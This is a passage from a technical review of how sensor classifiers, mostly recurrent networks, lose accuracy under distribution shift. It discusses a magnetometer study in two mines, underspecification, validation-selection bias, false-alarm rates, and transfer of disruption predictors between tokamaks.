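| Unseen person, also on an unseen phone | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.611 |

When the same configurations were compared, the random split overestimated performance by a median of 0.143 for a new phone and 0.413 for a new person. The splits used different learning-rate schedules, but a separate check found that this changed the result by about 0.007. The measured performance on an unseen phone is probably still too high, because all three phones were held together in a bracket and the other two recorded the same walks.

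The inflated score on the random split did not identify the best configuration. Over all 112 configurations, the rank correlation between the random split and the other two splits was 0.33 and 0.30. This weak agreement came entirely from 16 negative-control configurations, which received only the total field strength and scored close to zero under every split. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so the higher scorers tended to do worse on a new phone or person. The rankings for the unseen phone and the unseen person agreed well, with a correlation of 0.82 when the control was excluded.

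The choice of inputs probably explains part of this reversal. Adding the phone's attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw) to the three components of the magnetic field raised median precision on the random split by 0.167 in the silver mine and 0.010 in the uranium mine. It lowered precision by 0.087 and 0.202 respectively with an unseen phone, and by 0.049 and 0.174 with an unseen person. In the uranium mine, adding attitude improved precision for an unseen person in none of the 144 matched pairs. Attitude may identify a particular walk rather than a place. That explains the loss with a new person better than the loss with a new phone, since the phones in the bracket all tilted together. Attitude also helped some networks with poorer magnetic inputs, even under shift.

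After 34 months the team returned to the silver mine and tested the networks without retraining them. The person whose data had been held out carried a phone model that had not existed during training. Only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible. On those, networks using the three field components reached a median precision of 0.422, about 18 times the level of guessing. Scored on all 95 classes, the median precision was 0.187, 47 points below the 0.656 from the original validation. About half of that drop occurs because the 53 inaccessible classes count as zero. Real changes in the magnetic signals can account for at most the other 23 points, and possibly less, because the markers had been removed and the team had to reconstruct where the segments began.

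The remaining errors were often large. In two configurations the team examined closely, the median wrong answer was four segments from the correct one, or roughly 100 metres. Networks trained under the stricter splits held up no better over time than those from the random split (medians of 0.343, 0.342 and 0.333), so a grouped split improves the estimate of performance more than the network itself.

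Platte and colleagues disclose many limitations. Only two people walked each mine, and the return visit consisted of two walks. In the uranium mine each person always carried the same phones, so the effect of the phone can't be separated from the effect of the person. The training logs do not include the optimiser, the input scaling or the random seeds. For one input set, the archived evaluation code had multiplied some scores by 0.8 or 0.7 without explanation, and the team reversed this. These limitations make the exact figures uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain a drop from 0.99 to 0.53.

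### Equal validation scores, different networks

Suppose two sensors on a pump always agree in the training and validation data, so that $x_1=x_2$, and the classifier's score is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. All weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ then give identical scores on that data. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. If the second sensor later drifts by 1, the score changes by $w_2$, which is 0 for the weights (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). Validation curves can't be used to tell which of these weights the classifier has.

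In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which of these models the developer gets.

One of their cases is a recurrent network that reads hospital records in six-hour steps and predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three recurrent designs. On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale based on precision and recall. They then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning, and extra samples often mean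 a doctor is already worried, so a network can use the schedule as a clue. On the altered records, the scores fell and varied more. The predictions of two LSTMs that differed only in their seed changed very differently, with most of the flipped decisions occurring for different patients or times. A network trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary data, so accuracy had not required this clue.

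Accuracy can vary much more between copies of a model under stress than in validation. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

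Some shortcuts raise validation accuracy, as air pressure did for one classifier of the milling-machine recordings. Most training runs will learn such a shortcut, so repeated trainings fail in the same way, and the remedy is different data or inputs. With underspecification, repeated trainings fail in different ways, and engineers can use a suitable stress test to pick out the better networks.

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) gives a simpler sensor example, comparing two linear models that infer air temperature from humidity and chemical sensors. On later data the models had similar errors, calibration and sensitivity to noise, but the difference between their outputs changed systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė recommends training several models and preferring those that agree, even if they are slightly less accurate. The two models used partly different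 sensors by design, so the example is better evidence about the choice of inputs than about random seeds. Agreement also doesn't prove that models are correct, since they can share a mistake.

### Whether accuracy on familiar data carries over

There is a serious case for trusting validation accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested each on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets the two accuracies followed a nearly exact line,

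$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy})+b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99 for several new sets of everyday images and 0.98 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing the model's settings, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the line, not off it. Models saved after each epoch also stayed on it. For these shifts, a rising validation curve did mean rising accuracy on the new data.

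Even then, the developer needs data from the new conditions to find $a$ and $b$. If $a=1$, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would get 80% under shift when $b=-0.8$ and about 93% when $b=-0.2$.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one dataset, the model must detect tumours in tissue samples, and the shifted data come from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. A change of imaging equipment is more like a change of sensor than a new collection of everyday photographs is.

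In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases, on the tissue dataset and four of five others, where models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. An earlier large study had reported never seeing such a trade-off. Teney and colleagues point out that in these cases, researchers who select models by accuracy on familiar data will discard the ones that do best on shifted data, and so may never notice the pattern.

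Two papers from 2025 argue that the benchmarks produce much of the apparent agreement between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shifted test set can expose a model's reliance on misleading signals. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show this agreement, which suggests that those signals remain useful in the shifted data. A model that relies on them would then score well on both tests.

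The other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports tests of 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a new hospital system. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 when averaged over all the new images, but −0.60 within a subset containing 77% of them. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the chest lining.

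They found the subset by searching for a negative correlation, but they measured the correlation on models that were not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. Both checks make it less likely that the negative correlation is just a product of the search. In one dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images, so the problem is more serious in some datasets than in others.

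The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. If they range from poor to excellent, it will almost always be positive, because a model that has learned nothing fails everywhere. The 16 control configurations in the mine study had this effect. A developer normally chooses among models that all score well, and in the mines the correlation within that group was negative. High accuracy on familiar data therefore seems necessary but far from sufficient. Nobody has yet tested this on thousands of recurrent sensor classifiers, so we don't know how often the ranking reverses for them.

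### Selection on the validation set

Early stopping ends training when the validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs, usually keeping the weights from the best epoch. Tuning repeats this process with many settings and keeps the best one. Both make the selected model's validation score too high, because they favour models that scored well partly by chance.

Suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation set is worth 100 independent examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of

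$$\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}=0.04.$$

The largest of 50 independent normal values lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best setting would appear to reach about 89%. The real bias is smaller, because networks tested on the same windows tend to make the same mistakes. It is smaller still for early stopping, because the weights change little between neighbouring epochs. A separate test set removes this bias from the final score. The three-split comparison in the mines used validation scores, so if early stopping monitored the same data, those scores are also slightly too high. Scores on the recordings made 34 months later do not have this bias.

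A fresh test set from the same source does not help with the other difficulty, which is that selection favours whatever works on familiar data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) warns that settings tuned on the original data can be overfitted or overconfident on shifted data. It describes a correction that weights each validation loss by how much more common such readings will be in operation:

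$$\hat L_{\text{new}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}\,\ell_i.$$

Weighting the validation windows works for covariate shift when the validation set contains at least some windows of every relevant kind. If the plant has never run at full load, for example, there are no full-load windows to weight.

The rule for selecting a model can matter as much as the training method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for handling distribution shift on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of them. The paper concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the model.

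Replacing the familiar validation set with a small shifted one does not always improve model selection. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of attributes they had already seen separately. Choosing models by accuracy on familiar validation data usually worked better than choosing by accuracy on a single held-out combination. The models chosen this way still fell 9.26% short, on average, of the best accuracy reached at any point in training.

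### Averages and base rates

An average over windows gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose a classifier is right 99.5% of the time at normal loads and 20% of the time at full load, and full load makes up 3% of the validation windows. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.97\times0.995+0.03\times0.20=0.971.$$

A classifier can be nearly useless at full load even though its curve levels off at 97%, if full load is rare in the data. Macro-averaging over classes keeps poor performance on a rare class from being hidden in the average, but it doesn't do the same for a rare operating condition.

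Even class-by-class scores can hide a failure. In the mine, one configuration had an average precision of about 0.41 after 34 months, but its precision was zero for three of the 42 accessible classes. Two networks with other sets of inputs had median precisions of 0.355 and 0.340. The first assigned 41% of windows to parts of the mine that nobody had entered on the return visit, compared with 12% for the second. Precision on the accessible classes does not count those predictions, so Platte and colleagues report their share separately.

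Accuracy also hides how often a fast classifier will be wrong. A system that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it produces

$$10\times3{,}600\times0.001=36$$

false positives in every hour of harmless operation. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, there are 36,000 false positives for each fault. Lowering the rate to 0.01% would cut them to 3.6 an hour, but the accuracy curve would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is invisible on most plots.

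The number of alarms the operator receives depends on how the false positives are grouped. If they come in runs of ten, 36 false positives an hour produce 3.6 alarms an hour. Developers often require several positive decisions in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in three years. But neighbouring decisions rely on nearly the same readings, and if the errors come in runs of ten, the rule removes almost none of the alarms. Developers can only tell which case applies from long continuous recordings. The number that matters to the operator is the failure rate per hour of operation.

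### Repeated trainings and the number 59

A learning curve describes one training run. Platte and colleagues trained several configurations repeatedly on the same data, and one of them collapsed in 34 of 77 runs, putting every window in the same class and scoring 0.0003, far below the 0.011 expected from guessing. The other 43 runs scored between 0.067 and 0.746. The mean score was 0.325, which was clearly better than guessing on a standard statistical test, even though nearly half the networks had collapsed.

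A developer would notice a run's collapse in its curve, but the curve of a successful run does not show whether the next run will fail. Smaller failures are easier to miss. In another configuration, 8 of 282 runs scored about 0.70 and nearly all the others scored about 0.94. The original run was in the weaker group, with a score of 0.694, although the team had first recorded it as the best result for an unseen person. The team cannot reconstruct which data were used to validate the repeats, so the 0.94 is not evidence of accuracy on a new person.

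A cautious developer will want to know how poor an unlucky training run can be. Let $q$ be the 5% quantile, the score that 5% of training runs fall below. The probability that a single run scores at least $q$ is 0.95, and the probability that $n$ independent runs all do is $0.95^n$. In every other case, the worst run lies below $q$ and is therefore a valid lower bound for it. For 95% confidence,

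$$1-0.95^n\ge0.95\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4.$$

The chance that all runs lie above the 5% quantile $q$ is 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.8% with 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence that at least one run lies at or below $q$. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful when some runs collapse. Ten runs would give only 40% confidence, and the same bound for the 1% quantile needs 299 runs. In the mine study, 59 trainings of one configuration would take about 22 hours on a graphics processor. A sensor network with a few thousand weights should need much less time.

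The developer can directly test the one network that goes into operation, but only under conditions for which there are data. A large spread between repeated trainings is a warning that the data leave important behaviour undetermined, and the spread also matters whenever the operator retrains the network. Because all 59 runs use the same training and test data, the bound covers the randomness of training but not the choice of machines or people. If the developer installs the best of the 59 networks, its score on the data used to choose it is again too high.

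The networks can also be compared on unlabelled recordings by measuring how often their predictions agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.926 between model agreement and performance on two sets of shifted images. Such a comparison would not expose a shortcut that all the models share.

A safety requirement for accepting a configuration should be based on the errors the application can tolerate rather than on a multiple of chance. Platte and colleagues propose using a configuration only if its 5% quantile exceeds guessing by a chosen factor, such as 5 or 10. After 34 months, one configuration had a 5% quantile of 0.39 over 299 runs. It passed at a factor of 10 because guessing among 42 classes gives only 0.024, yet most of its location calls were probably wrong.

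### What to report in place of a curve

Learning curves belong in the developer's own records, as evidence that training worked properly. Someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs different information:

- Give the score for every held-out machine, person, device and period separately, along with the number of each. A random-split score can serve as an upper limit if the overlap between windows is stated next to it.
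- Train the final configuration at least 59 times and report the worst result under the grouped split. Plot all the results too, because a failure in 3% of runs can lie below the 5% quantile.
- State how many settings the developer tried, which data decided between them and which data decided when to stop.
- Fix the alarm threshold before the final test, then count missed alarms per event and false alarms per hour on continuous recordings.
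- Name the worst operating condition and list the expected conditions for which there were no test data.

For a hypothetical pump monitor, a developer might report holding out each of twelve pumps in turn and training the network 59 times for each. In the worst repetition, the monitor flagged 31 of 40 bearing faults in time and raised one false alarm per pump every 50 hours. On the worst pump, it flagged one of four faults. The developer tested no pump above 80% load.

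## Accuracy in unseen operating conditions and what improves it

One can split the joint distribution of the readings $x$ and the true class $y$ in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

In these terms, covariate shift changes $p(x)$, prior probability shift changes $p(y)$ and concept shift changes $p(y\mid x)$. Most changes in operation combine these effects:

- A new sensor, or an old one in a new place, changes the readings. For a disruption predictor, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation*, had 30 soft X-ray channels on J-TEXT, a medium-sized Chinese tokamak, but only 20 on the larger EAST.
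- A new load or speed changes the readings and sometimes their meaning. A vibration level that indicates a fault at low speed may be normal at high speed.
- A new machine or person can change everything at once. Magnetic fields take about 25 ms to diffuse through the plasma on J-TEXT and more than 500 ms on EAST, so the same warning sign may develop much more slowly on EAST.
- Ageing and upgrades change the readings gradually or in steps, and often the class frequencies too. Later JET campaigns ran at higher power and disrupted more often, as Kates-Harbeck and colleagues note.
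- A new kind of event produces readings whose class the training data did not settle. Zhu, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks*, grouped short sequences from the American tokamak Alcator C-Mod by similarity. About 40% of the disruptive ones fell among the harmless ones, mainly because molybdenum in the plasma had caused very fast collapses.

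A pure change in class frequencies is the easiest to handle. If the dangerous share was $\pi$ in training and is $\pi'$ in operation, developers can correct a well-calibrated score $p$ without retraining:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

For a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples, a danger score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of only 0.08 when 1% of operation is dangerous. A change in the proportion of dangerous operation alone doesn't affect AUC, so a large fall in AUC means that the signals or their meaning have changed.

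### Losses on other tokamaks

Kates-Harbeck and colleagues tested their LSTM across machines in 2019, when little evidence suggested that such transfer could work. The table gives the AUC 30 ms before the disruption. Profiles are temperature and density readings at many points between the core and the edge of the plasma.

| Training shots | Test shots | Boosted trees | LSTM | LSTM with profiles |
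|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D | DIII-D | 0.937 | 0.890 | 0.922 |
| JET, carbon wall | JET, beryllium wall | 0.893 | 0.952 | – |
| JET, carbon wall | DIII-D | 0.636 | 0.761 | – |
| DIII-D | JET, beryllium wall | 0.616 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| DIII-D and 21 from JET | Other JET, beryllium wall | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.911 |

The trees did slightly better than the LSTM when training and test shots were drawn at random from one machine, and worse in every other row. Part of that gap may come from the inputs, since the trees received only summaries of the last 32 ms. Most rows are hard to compare with each other because their test shots differ. For example, the LSTM's 0.952 on JET doesn't show that the wall change was harmless, because there is no matching score without the change. The last two rows have nearly the same test shots, and between them, adding 21 JET shots (five of them disruptive) to the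 training data raised the trees' AUC by 0.235 and cut the LSTM's lead from 0.20 to 0.03.

Zhu and colleagues found larger losses in 2020. In their hybrid network, convolutional layers pick out short patterns and two GRU layers combine them over ten time steps. They trained it on two machines and tested it on a third, 50 ms before the disruption:

| New machine | Trained on its own shots | Trained on the other two machines | With 20 shots from the new machine added |
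|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 0.973 | 0.788 | 0.819 |
| DIII-D | 0.947 | 0.622 | 0.741 |
| C-Mod | 0.801 | 0.564 | 0.605 |

These figures may still be optimistic, because the team relied on data that a new reactor could not supply before its first shots. It chose the network's settings by how well they worked on all three machines, and scaled each machine's signals by that machine's own mean and standard deviation.

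*DisruptionBench and Complimentary New Models* (Spangher, Bonotto and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from the same three machines' data. Its nine tasks include tests in which the training data contain none (zero-shot), a few or many of the test machine's shots. The baseline is the hybrid of Zhu and colleagues, which Spangher and colleagues elsewhere call a convolutional LSTM, although its recurrent layers are GRUs. The other three models are a random forest, a transformer and a convolutional network with continuous filters, none of which is recurrent. The convolutional network was the most consistent and reached an AUC of up to 0.97 on C-Mod in single-machine tests. The hybrid and the transformer beat it in some transfers between machines, especially when the training data contained little from the test machine.

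Chayapathy, Siebert and colleagues (2024) report zero-shot scores on this benchmark, with C-Mod as the new machine, in *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction*. An LSTM combined with a transformer reached an AUC of 0.571, a convolutional network 0.518 and a transformer 0.575. Trained on C-Mod alone, the same three reached 0.792, 0.791 and 0.742. The zero-shot versions would be nearly useless as alarms. C-Mod is probably the hardest of the three targets, because it is small and many of its disruptions are fast, so these scores don't contradict the better transfer between DIII-D and JET. They do show that good transfer between one pair of machines is weak evidence of good transfer between another pair.

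A shortcut may also inflate some scores on this dataset. According to *Disruption Bench*, a set of reading notes on the benchmark's preprint, the recorded sampling rate rises just before disruptions but not in harmless shots. The benchmark puts all signals on a common 5 ms grid by repeating the last known value. A network could still infer the original rate from how many times each value appears in a row, four times for a 20 ms interval and twice for a 10 ms one. A live system that samples at a constant rate would not provide this clue.

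Replacing a tokamak's wall can create operating conditions that a trained classifier has not seen. In *Plasma Instability Events Detection and Disruption Prediction in EAST Tokamak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network, not a recurrent one, on 6,545 EAST shots from before the machine received a full metal wall. The network predicts disruptions, detects two kinds of instability at the plasma edge and identifies the confinement mode. Its AUC for disruptions was 0.986 with the old wall and, without retraining, 0.965 with the new one. The AUC of an earlier EAST predictor had fallen from 0.97 to 0.72.

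The newer network's loss is larger than it looks, because the chance that it scores a harmless shot higher than a disruptive one rose from 1.4% to 3.5%. The standard deviation over 20 training runs also grew, from 0.002 to 0.009. The two predictors differ in their data, signals and design, so the comparison cannot show which difference limited the newer one's loss.

### Losses on other equipment

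In *Step Towards Generalization*, Reddy, Gupta and colleagues (2023) classified the condition of a hydraulic rock drill from three pressure sensors. The data covered eleven classes (ten faults and a healthy state) and eight operating regimes with different percussion pressures and feed forces. They trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and a residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) on one regime. All three reached at least 89% accuracy on validation data from that regime. In the neighbouring regime, accuracy fell to 42.48% for the residual network and 10.52% for the LSTM. Guessing would give about 9%.

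Reddy and colleagues tuned each network for the highest test accuracy, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the weak results. Jakobsson and colleagues had earlier reached 73% accuracy in changed conditions on the same drill, using only one of the sensors. Their method, dynamic time warping, stretches and compresses the time axis to match a signal to stored examples. The training conditions may have differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a method designed to allow for a plausible kind of variation can generalise better than a flexible network trained in only one operating regime.

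Classifiers other than recurrent networks also lose accuracy in unseen operating conditions. *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring* (Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider, 2025) compared four types of non-recurrent neural network with 70 combinations of classical features and simple classifiers. On seven datasets, including bearings, a hydraulic system and a gas sensor, all the methods were accurate with random splits. Accuracy fell significantly when the test data came from a load, machine or other condition absent from the training data. Under these shifts, the classical methods did better on four of the seven datasets, a nearly even split that is a reason to test both approaches. The team held out loads but not bearings in the CWRU data, so the loss on new bearings is probably larger.

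These results are consistent with the magnetometer study in two mines, where an LSTM scored almost perfectly when the data were split at random but did far worse on data from a new phone or person.

### Scaled inputs and the choice of channels

Some differences between machines disappear if engineers express the readings relative to a physical limit. The Greenwald fraction, for example, is the plasma's average density divided by an empirical limit that depends on the machine:

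$$n_G=\frac{I_p}{\pi a^2}.$$

Here $I_p$ is the plasma's current in millions of amperes, $a$ its minor radius in metres and $n_G$ the limit in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. With typical currents, a density of 0.5 in these units is 0.49 of the limit on J-TEXT and 0.71 of the limit on EAST. A threshold on the raw density would give the same result for both, even though EAST is much closer to its limit.

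The evidence for such inputs is mixed. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues considered physically motivated dimensionless combinations, but found that dividing each signal by its typical variation worked best. Shen and colleagues condensed the sensor channels of J-TEXT and EAST into the same 25 physical features. They summarised each sensor array by its variance, skewness and kurtosis, which can be compared even if the machines have different numbers of channels. Boosted trees trained on J-TEXT still reached an AUC of only 0.642 on EAST. Shen later reported a zero-shot AUC of about 0.9 on EAST using normalised parameters, in *Predicting disruption in future tokamaks with fewer data by more physics-guided*. Data quality had also improved, so scaling may not explain the whole improvement. At a detection rate of 90%, about 30% of harmless shots still raised an alarm.

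Time may need scaling as well, particularly for a recurrent classifier. Suppose it takes a step every millisecond and its forget gate averages 0.98. On the direct path through the cell, 60% of a stored value remains after 25 ms, but only 0.004% after 500 ms. A memory that suits J-TEXT could therefore be much too short for EAST. Lengthening the time step in proportion to the machine's time scale would help, provided it doesn't lose the sensors' fast signals. Zhu and colleagues used steps of 5 ms on C-Mod, 10 ms on DIII-D and 25 ms on EAST, but did not compare these with using the same step on all three machines.

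Removing a channel can help if its link to the class holds only in the training conditions. Jia and colleagues found that weakly related signals made networks with a single task less accurate. Their own network processes 16 groups of signals separately and gives each group a weight for each task,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}e^{v_j/T}},$$

where training adjusts the numbers $v_i$ and the constant $T$ sets how unequal the weights can become. The starting values of $v_i$ reflect which signals physicists consider relevant to the task. The network can therefore play down a group without the developer having to delete it.

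Adding channels can help too. Adding profiles raised the LSTM's AUC from 0.817 to 0.836 in the transfer from DIII-D to JET. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues stored the profiles by magnetic flux, a coordinate that runs from core to edge in any tokamak, rather than by position in metres. Developers can't easily tell from familiar data whether a channel will transfer, as the phone's attitude showed in the mines. They should therefore compare sets of channels on a held-out machine or condition, and keep another for the final test.

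### Augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training traces, with the same labels, so that the classifier learns to ignore the alteration. Common methods for sensor data add noise, cut out slices or warp the time axis. Alterations can also imitate known problems. Multiplying a channel by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 imitates calibration errors, and blanking it for a while imitates a loose cable.

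An alteration can also make the label wrong. If a fault is recognisable by its vibration frequency, stretching the signal in time may make it look like a different fault. Goodarzi and colleagues point out that choosing safe alterations requires expert knowledge of each dataset.

Chayapathy and colleagues trained a second network to produce the alterations. It splits a trace into a slow trend and the remainder, and changes both in ways that make it hard for a third network to match the altered copies of a trace. A limit on the size of the changes keeps the copies realistic. By a standard measure of distance between time series, these copies were about half as far from the originals as those from a common augmentation library. The zero-shot AUCs on C-Mod were:

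| Augmentation | LSTM with transformer | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 0.518 | 0.575 |
| Standard | 0.571 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| Learned | 0.609 | 0.546 | 0.527 |

No method helped all three networks, and none produced a usable alarm. Averaged over four tasks with different amounts of C-Mod data, learned augmentation raised the AUC by 0.001, 0.016 and 0.008. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Kates-Harbeck and colleagues saw random variation of about 0.01 between runs of their model, so most of these gains could be due to chance. Standard augmentation lowered the average for the first two networks. Augmentation is easy to try, but these results give no reason to expect it to make up for the differences between machines.

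### Aligning features across conditions

Domain generalisation trains a classifier on data from several operating conditions so that it works in a new one without any data from it. Domain adaptation uses some data from the new condition, with or without labels. Both are often designed to give the features the same distribution in every condition, so that a decision rule learned in one condition also works in another.

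Correlation alignment, or CORAL, does this for the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let $C_S$ be the covariance on the existing machine and $C_T$ the covariance on the new one. CORAL looks for a matrix $A$ that makes the existing machine's data resemble the new machine's:

$$\min_A\;\lVert A^\top C_SA-C_T\rVert_F^2,\qquad A=C_S^{-1/2}\,C_T^{1/2}.$$

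The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the solution holds when $C_S$ is invertible. Multiplying the old data by $C_S^{-1/2}$ removes the correlations between features and gives each feature a variance of 1. Multiplying the result by $C_T^{1/2}$ then gives the features the variances and correlations of the new machine's data. With one feature, the two steps multiply it by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed data and uses it directly on the new machine.

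Shen and colleagues tried this from J-TEXT to EAST with boosted trees, not a recurrent network. They had 110 EAST shots for the alignment, ten of them disruptive:

| Training data | AUC on EAST | Disruptions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-TEXT only | 0.642 | – | – |
| J-TEXT mixed with 110 EAST shots | 0.764 | 73% | 28% |
| J-TEXT aligned to all 110 shots together | 0.797 | 91% | 47% |
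| J-TEXT aligned separately for each class | 0.890 | 90% | 26% |
| 1,896 EAST shots | 0.936 | 93% | 16% |

Aligning each class separately made most of the difference. One weakness of aligning everything together is that the covariance also depends on class frequencies. If two classes have the same internal covariance $C_W$, their averages differ by $d$, and a share $\pi$ of the data is dangerous, then

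$$C=C_W+\pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top.$$

CORAL can increase errors when only the proportion of dangerous readings changes. For example, a feature might have a variance of 1 within each class and averages of 0 for harmless readings and 4 for dangerous ones. If half the old data and a tenth of the new data are dangerous, the total variances are 5 and 2.44, even though each class has the same distribution in both. CORAL therefore multiplies the old data by 0.70, which moves the best boundary from 2 to 1.4 and raises the share of harmless new readings above it from 2.3% to 8%.

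Aligning by class avoids this problem but needs labelled disruptions from the new machine. With 25 features, each covariance matrix has 325 separate entries to estimate. Ten disruptive shots, each with a 125 ms danger period sampled once per millisecond, provide 1,250 readings, but most are nearly identical to their neighbours. The estimate must therefore be rough, and another ten shots might give a noticeably different result.

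In a neural network, developers can instead add a penalty to the training loss. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, use

$$L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

where $d$ is now the number of features inside the network. A recurrent classifier could apply the same penalty to its hidden states, but the tokamak results for CORAL come from trees and a transformer.

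### A few recordings from the new machine

A few labelled shots often help more than a better algorithm. In the JET test by Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, performance generally rose with each added disruptive shot and levelled off after about seven. Using the earliest shots instead of random ones made little difference, which is encouraging because a new machine can supply only its earliest shots.

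Zhu and colleagues examined which data from old machines are worth keeping when training a classifier for a new one. With EAST as the new machine and few of its disruptions available, their best AUC, 0.959, came from training on 20 disruptive and 5,995 harmless EAST shots and 1,424 disruptive shots from C-Mod and DIII-D. The AUC fell when they removed the old machines' disruptions, EAST's disruptions or half of EAST's harmless shots, and when they added harmless shots from the old machines. The same pattern held whichever machine they treated as new.

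They conclude that harmless operation is specific to each machine, while the approach to a disruption is similar everywhere. Because nearly all the disruptive examples come from other machines and all the harmless ones from EAST, a network could lower its training loss by recognising the machine instead of the approaching disruption. The high score on EAST's own disruptions shows that the network learned more than that. A developer who mixes data this way for pumps or engines also needs to include faults from the new machine in the test set.

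Healthy recordings are usually easy to obtain, so this approach suits many industrial uses. ITER, however, would first have to collect thousands of harmless shots, and 20 disruptions may already be too many. Examples also tend to be fewest in the most dangerous conditions. In *Disruption Prediction for Future Tokamak Reactors from Different Perspectives*, Zheng, Ai and colleagues grouped shots by plasma current and found that adding ten shots from the highest-current group to the training data improved prediction for that group.

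With very few new shots, old data can do harm. Zheng and colleagues trained a network, not described as recurrent, on two or 20 EAST shots, half of them disruptive, with and without 1,021 shots from J-TEXT. One version penalises predictions that conflict with known physical limits, and another must also reconstruct physical features linked to disruptions. Their scores were:

| Training shots | No physics guidance | Physical limits | Reconstruction |
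|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from EAST | 0.799 | 0.836 | 0.804 |
| 2 from EAST, 1,021 from J-TEXT | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.776 |
| 20 from EAST | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| 20 from EAST, 1,021 from J-TEXT | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.948 |

With two EAST shots, the J-TEXT data lowered the score in both versions with physics guidance. With 20, the effect was more consistent, and the score rose by about 0.04 to 0.05 in every version. Results from two shots must depend heavily on which two are used, so the small differences in the upper half of the table mean little.

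The same team also built an alarm for a machine's very first shot. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the signals and tries to reconstruct them, and it is convolutional rather than recurrent. Large reconstruction errors $E_i$ raise the alarm. The training loss is

$$\frac1n\Big[\sum_{\text{harmless}}E_i+\alpha\,\frac{n_N}{n_D}\sum_{\text{disruptive}}\frac{1}{E_i}\Big],$$

where $n_N$ and $n_D$ are the numbers of harmless and disruptive samples and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the disruptive ones. The loss rewards small errors on harmless data and large errors on disruptive data, and the second sum simply drops out while there are no disruptions. Starting from J-TEXT data and retraining regularly as EAST shots arrived, the system caught 85.9% of disruptions with false alarms on 6.2% of harmless shots. Those rates cover the whole sequence of shots, and Zheng and colleagues say that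 false alarms are more frequent than acceptable at the beginning.

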